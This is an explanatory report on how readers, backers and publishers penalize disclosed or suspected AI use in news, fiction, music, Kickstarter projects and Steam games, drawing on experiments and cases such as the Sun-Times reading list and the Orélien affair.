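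Readers suspect real photos of being AI about as often as they suspect AI images, which weakens the penalty as a deterrent. If each reader who suspects AI were 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, an outlet with an unlabeled AI image would lose 4.6 sign-ups per 100 readers, because 45.8 percent suspect AI. An outlet with an uncredited real photo would lose 4.7, because 47.2 percent suspect it too. Credits and labels change this only slightly. Crediting the photo lowers the loss to 4.3, and labeling the AI image raises it to 5.2. Even with the label, barely half of readers later said that the picture was AI, although readers in every group spent over 90 seconds on the page on average.

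The 10-point figure may overstate the effect of suspicion, because the researchers did not assign beliefs at random. They asked about the picture after the sign-up decision, and people who had already decided against the outlet may have been readier to call its picture fake. Wary people may also be more likely both to suspect AI and to decline newsletters. The label is a better test because readers were shown it at random. Using only the extra suspicion that the label caused, Adena and colleagues again found that readers who suspected AI rated the outlet lower. The same method gave a negative estimate for sign-ups, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

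### What readers think the label means

One participant who saw the label under the picture wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." Earlier research suggests that many readers make the same assumption. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw true and false headlines, some by journalists and some by ChatGPT, and rated how accurate each was or how willing they would be to share it.

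The label "AI-generated" lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for the label "false." The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and whether ChatGPT or journalists had written them. The quality of ChatGPT's work cannot explain this, because participants who saw no labels rated its headlines as slightly more accurate than the journalists'.

In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. The label had no detectable effect on ratings when participants were told that AI had only polished a journalist's text or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings by about as much as it did with no explanation. Participants who received no explanation had apparently assumed that no journalist was involved.

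In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon found that labeling a story as AI-generated lowered trust in the news organization, even though readers judged the article equally accurate and fair with or without the label. They gave each of 1,483 Americans one of three real AI-generated stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders, or the investigation of Hunter Biden, and attributed it to an invented news organization. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in the organization averaged 5.9 without the label and 5.5 with it, a Cohen's d of a little under 0.2. As Altay and Gilardi point out, Toff and Simon had described the AI as fully autonomous, so they measured the reaction to the most extreme kind of use.

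More than 80 percent of participants wanted news organizations to disclose AI use, although disclosure made them trust the organization less. Toff and Simon call this the "dilemma of AI disclosure." The drop in trust came mainly from people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work. This is a problem for publishers because the readers who trust news most are probably also the most likely to pay for it. Listing the sources the AI had used offset most of the loss.

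### How much detail to give

If readers distrust the label because they imagine a newsroom without journalists, a fuller explanation should reassure them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory in the Netherlands. Every participant read four articles with no notice about AI, then eight more with either a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notice listed the tasks AI had done, said that a human editor had reviewed the text, and gave an address for reporting errors. In some articles AI had made only small changes to a published story, and in others it had written most of the text.

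The researchers recruited 40 people and analyzed data from 34, excluding those who had overlooked a notice. Participants could spend a token to see the source behind an article. They believed tokens were scarce, but the supply was unlimited. After each set of four articles, they said whether they would subscribe to the invented outlet that had published them.

| Notice | Tokens spent per article | Would subscribe |
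|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 50% |
| One line | 0.42 | 44% |
| Detailed | 0.46 | 28% |

The detailed notice did worse than the single line. When it introduced articles that AI had largely written, 22 percent of participants would subscribe, a statistically significant drop from 50 percent. Trust in lifestyle articles also fell, while trust in political articles held steady. Yet when all participants saw both notices, 22 preferred the detailed notice and 11 preferred the single line. Many of those who liked the single line wanted a link to more information.

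Interviewees said they had spent tokens mostly out of interest in the topic, so checking a source did not always mean doubting the article. Subscriptions depended more on trust. One participant saw no point in paying an outlet that had AI do most of the work, since they could get the same news directly.

These results seem to conflict with Altay and Gilardi's, whose participants stopped penalizing AI once they learned that its role was small. The wording may explain some of the difference. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, whereas the detailed one listed content structuring, language refinement and suggestions for fact-checking, which makes AI's role sound much larger. The evidence is also thin, because each notice reached fewer than 20 people, so two or three different answers would have changed the subscription rates noticeably. Because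 the articles without a notice always came first, boredom or growing familiarity with the tokens could also have caused part of the change.

Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes larger tests in which ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland placed AI disclosures in real stories. Here too, many readers brought a general discomfort with AI to the stories they read.

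### Labels on true and false claims

An experiment published in 2026 found that people were more likely to believe false posts about science when the posts were labeled as AI-generated. This is evidence against the argument that reputational penalties protect accuracy by making the public less likely to believe AI's mistakes. Researchers asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, which ChatGPT had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four posts were accurate and four repeated rumors that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that AI had generated it.

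The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of the false ones. People with negative attitudes to AI marked the accurate posts down further. On food safety, the notice still raised their ratings of the false posts, but by less than it raised other people's.

The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim sound more factual, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes a good explanation less convincing. They add that the Chinese public is more favorable to AI than Western audiences are. A simpler reason may be that the notice just made readers less sure of their judgment. A pretest had selected accurate posts that people found believable and false ones that they mostly did not, so greater uncertainty would move both sets of ratings toward the middle of the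 scale.

Either way, the label made readers worse at telling true posts from false ones. Altay and Gilardi's label did not help American and British readers do this, because it lowered belief in true and false headlines about equally. They therefore recommend labeling false content as false, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A penalty could still protect accuracy indirectly, by discouraging publishers from using a tool that makes more mistakes than their reporters do. But an editor who spends an afternoon verifying an AI draft would get the same label and lose the same trust as one who prints the draft unread, so the penalty gives neither a reason to check. Both can also avoid the penalty by leaving the label off.

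### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

Mistakes can expose AI use that a newsroom did not disclose. On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a 64-page summer supplement called "Heat Index," which included a list of 15 books to read on vacation. The authors were real and well known, but Futurism's *Slop in Print* reported that ten of the books did not exist. These were the first ten titles on the list, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025).

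Readers noticed within days that a summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* included books that don't exist. A freelance writer then admitted that he had used AI for the list and not checked the result. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he told the technology site 404 Media in *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*.

He was not working for the Sun-Times. 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* revealed that the paper had licensed the supplement from King Features, a Hearst subsidiary, and that the Philadelphia Inquirer had also run it. In the follow-up report, quoted by Willison (2025), a spokesman for Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the Sun-Times, said that nobody there had reviewed the section and that it had not usually reviewed King Features inserts.

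The writer faced the most obvious penalty when King Features stopped working with him, saying he had not disclosed his use of AI, according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List. There's Just One Problem*. The Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for that edition. Its chief executive, Melissa Bell, called the errors unacceptable and said it was just as unacceptable that the paper had not told readers that outsiders produced the section. Staff worried about damage to the trust they had worked hard to earn.

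The Sun-Times' name was on the cover, so readers blamed the paper. Unlike the buyers in Klein and Leffler's model, they blamed it for a failure that began with a supplier, which most of them had probably never heard of. That gave the Sun-Times a reason to inspect what it buys, even though it had not known about the AI. King Features sells to newspapers, so the reputation it has to protect is with editors.

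It is much harder to tell whether the paper lost readers or revenue. No figure for canceled subscriptions appears to be public, and the paper was in financial trouble before the list came out. Two months earlier it had announced that 20 percent of its staff had accepted buyouts, KPBS (2025) reported, and Poynter put the expected savings at $4.2 million. If circulation fell that summer, the loss of popular columnists might have been the cause.

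Later signs of support are just as ambiguous. After Congress cut funding for public media, WBEZ, the radio station with the same owner, raised more than $3 million from individual donors in an emergency campaign, according to Axios' *The future of Chicago media* (2026). In a job advertisement, Chicago Public Media claims nearly 97,000 members. Evidently the reading list did not make supporters leave en masse. But the donors were responding to the funding cut, and many may have cared more about the radio station than the newspaper, so the campaign is weak evidence of how many newspaper readers the list drove away.

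### Who pays when a newsroom is caught

At Ars Technica, a technology site, the penalty again fell most visibly on the writer. In February 2026 the site published an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to a real person. It retracted the article two days later, and its *Editor’s Note* (2026) called the episode a serious failure of the site's standards. The site then fired the reporter, who covered AI, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* describes readers as angry, but their anger does not show whether the site lost subscriptions or advertising.

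Dismissals can deter reporters even if few readers leave, because an editor who fears for the publication's reputation will punish the person responsible. But this works only if someone discovers the AI use. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists cases that came to light almost by accident. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the author sent an invoice under a different name. Editors had caught a supposed freelancer at Wired the same way a year earlier.

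Some publishers also have less trust to lose. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, reports that by October 2026 one AI-assisted writer was producing most of the business site Quartz, at more than 50 stories a day. A month earlier, Owens (2026), in *AI slop will not save legacy newspapers*, relayed a report that AI generated as much as 20 percent of the content at McClatchy, a newspaper chain that had just laid off more than 90 journalists. Much of that content covered obscure health trends and other topics with no local connection.

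A reader who clicks on such a story from a search page may never learn the paper's name, let alone subscribe, but the publisher can still earn money from the visit. Owens thinks the strategy will fail anyway, because it weakens the brand and leaves the chain more dependent on automatically placed advertising, which is losing value. That would be a kind of reputational penalty, but it would develop slowly, and the chain could easily mistake it for the decline that newspapers have suffered for years.

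## Fiction and music made with AI

Readers rate a short story lower when they believe AI wrote it, even if a person wrote every word. Worry about factual mistakes may explain why some newspaper readers distrust AI, but it hardly applies to a short story. Publishers and prize juries have reacted far more harshly than readers.

### The same story with a different author

The largest body of evidence is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), which reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants and whose abstract appears in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). Each participant read a poem or story, usually written by ChatGPT, and was told that the author was either AI or a person. That person was usually an anonymous amateur, described as a participant in an earlier study. Even so, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent across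 all the experiments, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

Raj and colleagues then tried to make the penalty disappear.

| What the researchers varied | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | No consistent change |
| Poetry or prose; happy, sad or neutral subject | No consistent change |
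| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not when repeated |
| Asking readers to judge artistry or objective quality | No change |
| Having readers first read about AI's abilities | No change |
| Giving the AI a name and other human traits | Larger in one experiment, no change in four others |
| Saying that a person wrote the text with AI | About as large as for AI alone |
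| Rating creativity, quality, enjoyment or overall appeal | Present on all four, though not in every experiment |

Testing this many variations will produce a few exceptions by chance. The researchers repeated the experiments that seemed to show exceptions, and the exceptions did not replicate.

In Raj and colleagues' last experiment, 1,572 people read winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition held between 2018 and 2022. Compared with stories they believed a person had written alone, participants rated the appeal of stories they believed AI had written 0.393 points lower, and that of stories they believed a person had written using AI 0.390 points lower. If readers behave this way outside experiments, a novelist who admits to a little help from AI loses about as much as one who admits that AI wrote the whole book, and so has no reputational reason to limit the help. Altay and Gilardi's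 participants penalized AI use in news, but not when told that AI had only polished a journalist's text. Raj and colleagues did not specify what the AI had contributed, so their readers may have imagined a large role.

The researchers think readers penalize AI writing because it seems less authentic to them. Several experiments asked participants how authentic the writing seemed, and in each one, those who saw the AI label rated it less authentic. When the researchers adjusted for these authenticity ratings, in effect comparing readers who found the text equally authentic, the label no longer had a detectable negative effect on how readers rated the writing overall.

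This pattern could arise because readers find a story labeled as AI-made less authentic and like it less for that reason. It could also arise because they dislike the story for some other reason and then call it inauthentic. The researchers assigned only the labels at random, so they could not rule out the second explanation. In some experiments, how much effort readers thought had gone into the text, or how well they thought its author understood human feelings, explained the penalty about as well as authenticity did. But authenticity still predicted ratings after the researchers adjusted for all the other explanations they had measured.

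### From ratings to sales

A 6.2 percent drop would lower a story's rating from 5.0 to about 4.7 on a seven-point scale. The effect on sales could be much smaller or much larger, depending on how many buyers were close to choosing something else. Suppose 1,000 people are about to buy a $10 novel. If 900 would have paid $15, making the book slightly less appealing would lose at most the other 100 sales. If most were hesitating between it and a similar romance, several hundred could buy the other book instead.

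Participants in the experiments also rated a text after reading it, whereas people usually buy a novel based on its cover, its description and other people's opinions. An AI label that would only slightly lower readers' rating of a book might stop them from opening it at all.

In one experiment, Raj and colleagues let 864 participants give up 10 cents of their pay to read another piece of writing, and the AI label made no detectable difference to how many did. But ten cents is very little, and the basic AI label did not significantly reduce the story's appeal in that experiment either. Platforms that label AI work before people pay for it offer better evidence of how much money creators lose.

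### A composer with an Academy Award

Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, describes an experiment he ran with Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent to test whether people are more tolerant of AI use by an established artist than by a beginner. Participants listened to a short piece of music, supposedly from an upcoming video game. The researchers told some that the composer was Hans Zimmer, who has won Academy Awards for his film scores, and told others that it was a first-year music student. Some participants in each group also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology."

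Zimmer and the student both lost standing when participants learned about the AI, despite Zimmer's reputation. But participants assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less than the student had, so he kept more of the credit for the music. Zimmer also has more future commissions to lose than a student, but the experiment measured opinions of composers, not whether anyone would still hire them.

In a second experiment, participants judged an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. In one version he said he used AI in his creative work, and in another he said he used it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling. In a third he said he avoided AI because creativity should come from a person's own thoughts and experiences, and in a fourth he did not mention AI. Disclosing AI use harmed his reputation. Participants thought at least as well of him when he did not mention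 AI as when he said he avoided it.

This result is a problem for the unraveling argument, which depends on people who don't use AI being the first to disclose that. The illustrator who used no AI gained by announcing it, but the advertising employee gained nothing. If people who work without AI have no reason to say so, most of them won't, and people who do use AI can stay silent without attracting attention.

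Participants may have assumed that an employee who said nothing about AI was not using it, especially since they had just read how creative he was. In that case, a "no AI" claim could become valuable once people expect AI everywhere. They may instead have doubted the claim, in which case such declarations will stay worthless until creators can prove them. Some participants may also have found his remark about creativity a little self-righteous.

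### When readers do not know who wrote it

Readers might dislike AI fiction because they have read some and found it bad. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested how people judge the writing when they do not know where it came from. The researchers had writers from leading American creative writing programs and three AI models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side and chose the better one. Twenty-eight of the readers had trained as writers, and 516 were college-educated members of the public.

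When the AI models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers leaned toward the AI passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. After that, both groups preferred the AI passages. The researchers estimated that a trained reader would choose the AI passage as better written 58 percent of the time, and a general reader 70 percent.

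The human writers were assigned to imitate someone else and might have done better in their own voices. A 450-word passage also can't show whether a plot holds together over 300 pages. The general readers agreed very little about which passages were better. On the other hand, the models date from 2024, and current ones are considerably stronger.

Readers in Raj and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to prize-winning human stories that they believed were AI-generated, while readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study preferred AI passages to expert human ones when they did not know the source. The studies used different texts and readers, but together they strongly suggest that the disclosure penalty depends on a work's origin and not on its quality. Writers who use AI therefore cannot escape the penalty by using a better model, but a better model may help them hide their use of AI. Pangram,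 the detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers, identified 97 percent of the passages produced by ordinary prompting but 3 percent of those produced by fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81.

One reply is that origin is part of what people pay for when they buy art. A collector who discovers that a painting is a forgery wants her money back, even though the picture looks the same. A reader may likewise value a novel about exile partly because someone who has experienced exile wrote it. If so, buyers learn from the AI label that the work lacks something they wanted. Readers who pay less for an openly AI-made novel are then not punishing anyone, just as a buyer who pays less for a print than for a painting is not punishing the printer. But a novelist who conceals the use of AI has misled readers, however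 good the book is.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that after some writers learned they had preferred AI passages in a blind test, many of them came to value writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the quality of the text. This change may be sincere, though a skeptic could object that they changed their criterion only once the old one favored AI. People often learn what they care about only when they have to choose, and until recently no one had to choose between a good text and one written by a person.

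### Suspicion without a label

Readers outside an experiment rarely see an AI label on a book, so they have to guess whether AI wrote it. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of bestsellers in eight categories. He used an AI model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and the scores largely matched those from a second model and a human check on samples. About 4.4 percent of the reviews expressed this suspicion. The share was 35 percent for books about generative AI and below 6 percent in every other category.

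Some reviewers had good evidence, such as illustrations with telltale errors or an author who did not appear to exist. Others pointed to dashes or a generic style, and 7 of the 36 accusations that Dibia analyzed in detail included no evidence. Two reviewers made the accusation about books from 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT existed. "AI-generated" has evidently become a way to call writing dull, so an author can be accused without having used AI.

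Suspicion did not seem to hurt the books' places on the bestseller lists. The suspected books had a median rank of 5.5 and the others 7.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In half of the critical reviews that Dibia collected for *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, a self-published guide to making money with AI, the reviewers suspected AI authorship, yet the book averaged 4.1 stars across more than 4,600 ratings and reviews. However, Dibia chose only books that were already selling well, so he would have missed any that suspicion had driven off the list.

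An author who depends on an agent or a publisher is more exposed. Jerry Falade lost a $2 million book deal in 2026 when his own agents withdrew his novel, according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). The agents say that an editor raised questions and that parts of Falade's account then changed. Falade says he used AI only for research, and the agents have not explained how they reached their conclusion. The novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, accused of using AI to write *Wild Horse Country*, said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to show she wrote it herself, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Writers who throw away their drafts lack this kind of evidence, as did the illustrator who kept no sketches.

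### The withdrawal of *Shy Girl*

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard that it was already selling in Britain and planned to release in the United States on May 19. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of how AI fiction differs from human fiction, calls *Shy Girl* the first commercially published novel canceled over AI allegations.

Readers and reviewers objected before Hachette became concerned, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). The publishing consultant Thad McIlroy thought someone at Hachette had probably known about the online discussion, since publishers usually buy self-published novels because people are talking about them. Then The New York Times approached Hachette with evidence that Ballard had relied heavily on AI. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations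 That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a day later the publisher canceled the American edition and said it would discontinue the British one.

Hachette investigated and concluded that AI had generated large portions of the novel, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*. *StoryScope* reports that about 78 percent of the text was flagged as AI-generated. Ballard, the author, denies using AI and says that an editor she hired did.

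The timing suggests that Hachette feared a newspaper article more than complaints from readers, although its investigation might have led to the same decision a little later. Either way, Ballard's loss had little to do with how many readers minded. A 6 percent drop in ratings would have left her most of her audience, whereas the cancellation ended sales of the Hachette edition, even to readers who might have bought it anyway.

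### A French bestseller under suspicion

French readers were able to buy a novel involved in an AI scandal. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), the first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, follows a Haitian teacher on a long journey to Canada. Critics admired it, and publishers in more than 20 countries bought translation rights (Snaije, 2026, *In France, the Publishing Industry Endures an Autumn of Discontent*).

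On September 21, 2026, the novel won a prize from the bookselling chain Fnac. An anonymous account on X then posted screenshots in which Pangram rated the text as 97 to 100 percent likely to be AI-generated. Orélien and his French publisher, Grasset, denied it. Noovo Info's *L’Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection* (2026) reported that on September 25 the Goncourt Academy, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, removed the novel from its list to protect the prize's integrity.

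That same week the novel sold 18,256 copies and became the bestselling novel in France. Chauvin (2026), in *Ce roman controversé exclu de la sélection du Goncourt*, attributes the sales to curiosity about the scandal and quotes Roselyne Bachelot, a former culture minister, saying on television that it was too bad if AI had written the book. Bossa (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien*, reports that the book had sold 64,966 copies since its release on August 19, so it was selling about 10,000 copies a week before the scandal.

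Sales nearly doubled, but the Fnac prize came in the same week and would have raised them anyway. Buyers had also heard only an accusation, which the author and publisher rejected. Sales were slowing by mid-October, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026). That may have been a delayed penalty or the usual decline after a prize. The September figures show that a book can still sell despite a well-publicized suspicion of AI use.

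Publishers were less forgiving. On October 21, Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, stopped reprinting the novel and said it would publish nothing more by him. A week earlier, he had insisted that no sentence in the book came from a machine. Chauvin (2026), in *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, reports that independent experts had found AI tags in the metadata of several of his working files, and that he could not produce drafts from before the autumn of 2025. The tags suggest that an AI tool processed the files, but do not show how much of the novel it wrote. Orélien had also admitted plagiarizing in earlier stories and articles, so Boréal might have dropped him even without the AI. Most of his foreign deals appear to have fallen through, and the German publisher Rowohlt cited undisclosed AI use when it canceled its edition, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

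Philippe Jaenada, who won the Goncourt on November 3, said days later that he had used AI while writing his novel and had slipped one AI-written sentence into it. Snaije describes the reaction as comparatively muted. One acknowledged sentence is a much smaller matter than a novel that a detector flags almost in full. But Snaije also reports concern about a racial double standard, since Jaenada is white and accusations have fallen disproportionately on authors of color. People in French publishing asked why nobody had run other authors' novels through the detector. If accusers choose whom to check, an author's risk of exposure depends on who dislikes or distrusts them as well as on how they used AI.

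### Novels that sell with the AI undisclosed

Ballard and Orélien lost publishers, a penalty that self-published authors cannot face. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon through an AI detector and matched them to sales records. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text. Novels in which the detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI made up 20 percent of the titles and 12.1 percent of early sales. On average, these novels sold about half as many copies as novels with no detected AI text.

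Since no book carried a label, a disclosure penalty cannot explain that gap. Some readers may have guessed that the books were made with AI, but the books may also have been weaker, or their authors may have had fewer followers. Despite the gap, AI novels' share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful one sold 80,431 copies for $643,000.

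A romance novelist known as Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 AI-written novels in one year under 21 pen names and sold around 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 of each. If readers turn against one name, she can keep publishing under the other 20. Entangled Text reports that she has since told the Guardian her total is 370 novels, and she advises other authors who use AI not to disclose it.

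## Crowdfunding and art sites that require AI labels

None of the self-published novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study came with a disclosure about AI. Some online markets require sellers to disclose AI use. Kickstarter, a site where people pay for creative projects in advance, has done so since August 29, 2023. Because each project's funding is public, researchers can measure the penalty in dollars instead of ratings.

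### Kickstarter's rule

A Kickstarter creator describes a product, such as a board game or a gadget, and sets a funding goal and a deadline. Backers pledge money, usually in return for the product once it exists, and the creator receives nothing unless the pledges reach the goal. Backers have little information about the product except the creator's own description.

Kickstarter now requires creators to say how they plan to use AI and which parts of the project will be wholly original work, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Kickstarter says new projects will have to disclose whether they use AI*. Their answers appear on the project's page under the heading "Use of AI." *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) explains that Kickstarter's staff can ask for evidence, and that the company may suspend projects that hide AI use and ban creators who misrepresent it.

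### Comparing two changes

Wang and Liang studied 35,832 Kickstarter projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in money raised by AI projects after the rule with the change for other projects. This helps separate the rule's effect from a bad year for Kickstarter as a whole, and from any funding gap between the two groups that existed before the rule.

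Suppose AI projects typically raised $10,000 before the rule and $5,000 after it, while other projects went from $8,000 to $6,400, a 20 percent drop. Without the rule, AI projects would presumably have fallen by the same percentage, to $8,000. They raised $5,000 instead, so the estimated effect of the rule is a 37.5 percent reduction.

No project carried a disclosure before the rule, so Wang and Liang had to find AI projects some other way. They compiled 132 keywords, made up of technical terms such as "neural network," phrases that creators used, and the names of AI models. Any project with at least one keyword in its title or description counted as AI-related. About 5,300 projects did, or 15 percent, and the rest formed the comparison group. The researchers then estimated

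log(funds) = α + β₁·AI + β₂·After + β₃·(AI × After) + controls,

where AI is 1 for AI-related projects and 0 for others, and After is 1 for projects that ended under the rule. The controls include the funding goal, the category and the creator's earlier successes. β₃ measures how much more AI projects changed than others did. It came to –0.507, and since e to the power –0.507 is 0.602, AI projects raised 39.8 percent less than they otherwise would have. They also attracted 23.9 percent fewer backers, and their chance of reaching the goal fell by 5.7 percentage points.

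AI-related projects raised about 25 percent more than similar projects without AI before the rule, and about 25 percent less after it. The loss is several times larger than the 6 percent drop in ratings that Raj and colleagues found for stories with an AI label.

### What else could explain the loss

The design assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, but Wang and Liang found that the gap between the groups had stayed about the same over the previous year. A long-running decline in AI projects is therefore an unlikely explanation, though something else that happened around August 2023 could still be responsible.

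One possible explanation is the rest of the policy. Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) presented the policy as a matter of credit and consent as well as transparency. Creators of new AI tools, for example, had to describe their data sources and how those sources handled consent. Hollywood's writers were also on strike that summer, partly over AI, and backers may have turned against the technology for reasons unrelated to Kickstarter.

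The keywords also pick up projects that mention AI without using it. A comic about a rogue neural network would count as AI-related even if the author drew every panel. Only 1,220 projects disclosed AI use after the rule. If the 5,300 AI-related projects were spread evenly over the two years, about 3,000 of them ended under the rule, and most of those had no disclosure for backers to react to. The loss for projects that did disclose may therefore be larger than 39.8 percent.

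Wang and Liang checked this by matching each disclosing project with a similar one from before the rule, and doing the same for projects that did not disclose. By this method, disclosing projects raised 63 percent less. But the earlier projects may not have used AI, so the 63 percent could include any harm AI did to the projects themselves as well as the effect of disclosing its use.

The mix of projects may also have changed. Before the rule, a game designer could use AI art without mentioning it, and the game would have counted in the comparison group. Under the rule, the same designer had to disclose the AI art and might then have mentioned it in the description too, moving the game into the AI group. ChatGPT appeared four months into the study period and may have led to many hastily made AI projects that would have raised little money with or without the rule. The controls and the matching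 account only for differences that the researchers could measure.

Backers might also have moved their money from AI projects to those in the comparison group, in which case the gap between the groups would overstate what AI projects lost. But the other projects outnumbered AI projects by almost six to one, so such shifts could explain only a small part of the gap. The study gives good reason to think that disclosure cost creators money, but the true loss could be well above or below 40 percent.

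### How creators described their use of AI

Some disclosures did much more damage than others. Wang and Liang had an AI model judge how large a role AI played in each project and how specific and personal each disclosure was. Separate software measured how upbeat the wording was.

They then ran four preregistered experiments, one for each feature, with 318 Americans in total. Participants read either a real Kickstarter disclosure or a version that ChatGPT had rewritten to reverse the feature being tested, then rated their willingness to pledge from 1 to 7. The table's second column compares disclosing Kickstarter projects with one another, and the last two show the experiments' average ratings.

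| Feature of the disclosure | Funds raised, compared with disclosures without it | Willingness to pledge, with it | Willingness to pledge, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI central to the project | 0.45 times | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Specific explanation | 2.7 times | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Personal, honest wording | 3.3 times | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Very upbeat wording | 0.54 times | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Creators who write carefully about AI may also make better products, so the Kickstarter figures may exaggerate the effect of wording. When the researchers considered all four features together, specific and personal disclosures were each associated with about twice the funds. The experiments are better evidence of cause because participants were randomly assigned to see one version or the other. But each experiment had only about 80 participants, and the averages exclude a total of 52 people who misjudged the feature they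 were shown, although including them changed little. The experiments show which disclosures do less harm, but they can't show how much harm disclosure does, because every group read a project that included one.

Participants who read that AI had done most of the work rated the creator's competence 2.6 out of 7, compared with 5.8 when AI had played a small part. Upbeat wording made them suspect "AI washing," which means exaggerating what a product's AI can do. Doubts about competence and exaggeration are sensible for someone paying for a product that doesn't exist yet.

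Kickstarter backers penalized heavy use of AI more than light use, unlike the readers Raj and colleagues studied, so creators there have a reason to limit AI's role. Specific detail helped on Kickstarter but not in Prajod and colleagues' news experiment, where the longer notice made AI's role sound larger. A long list of what AI did may reassure people only if it also includes what the creator did.

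### Game sales on Steam

Steam, the main online store for PC games, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024. Developers describe this content in their own words, and shoppers cannot filter games by it, according to Stuff's *Are video game developers using AI?* (2026). In January 2026, Steam's owner, Valve, clarified that the rule does not cover tools that only make developers more efficient, such as coding assistants, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026).

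In *AI in Games*, Burton (2025), of the market research firm Game Oracle, studied paid games released on Steam between January and October 2025. Valve does not publish sales, so he used the number of reviews in a game's first month as a proxy. Among 9,879 games, those that disclosed AI received about 53 percent fewer reviews than games with similar publishers, developer experience and genre, according to PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam*.

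Unlike Wang and Liang, Burton had no period before the rule to compare with, so his estimate combines players' reaction to the disclosure with any differences between the games themselves. He calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the result only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and reduced reviews by 22 percent. A very small budget might do both. Still, he found no penalty among low-quality games and a larger one for accomplished developers, who, like famous newspapers, have more future sales to lose.

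fragwyz, in *Three years of AI on Steam*, reached a similar estimate from all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. Comparing games launched in the same month, the blogger found that those with an AI disclosure were about 55 percent as likely as others to reach 100 reviews. Some successful games added the disclosure only after release, however, so their first buyers never saw it. That would make the disclosure look less harmful than it is.

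Players' opinions of the games are harder to interpret. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) compared 166,745 reviews of games that disclosed AI with 341,447 reviews of games that use procedural generation, an older technique that builds levels or worlds from programmed rules. Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4 percent of the time and the procedural games 86.3 percent of the time. Much of the gap came from free games; among paid games, the figures were 78.9 and 86.9 percent.

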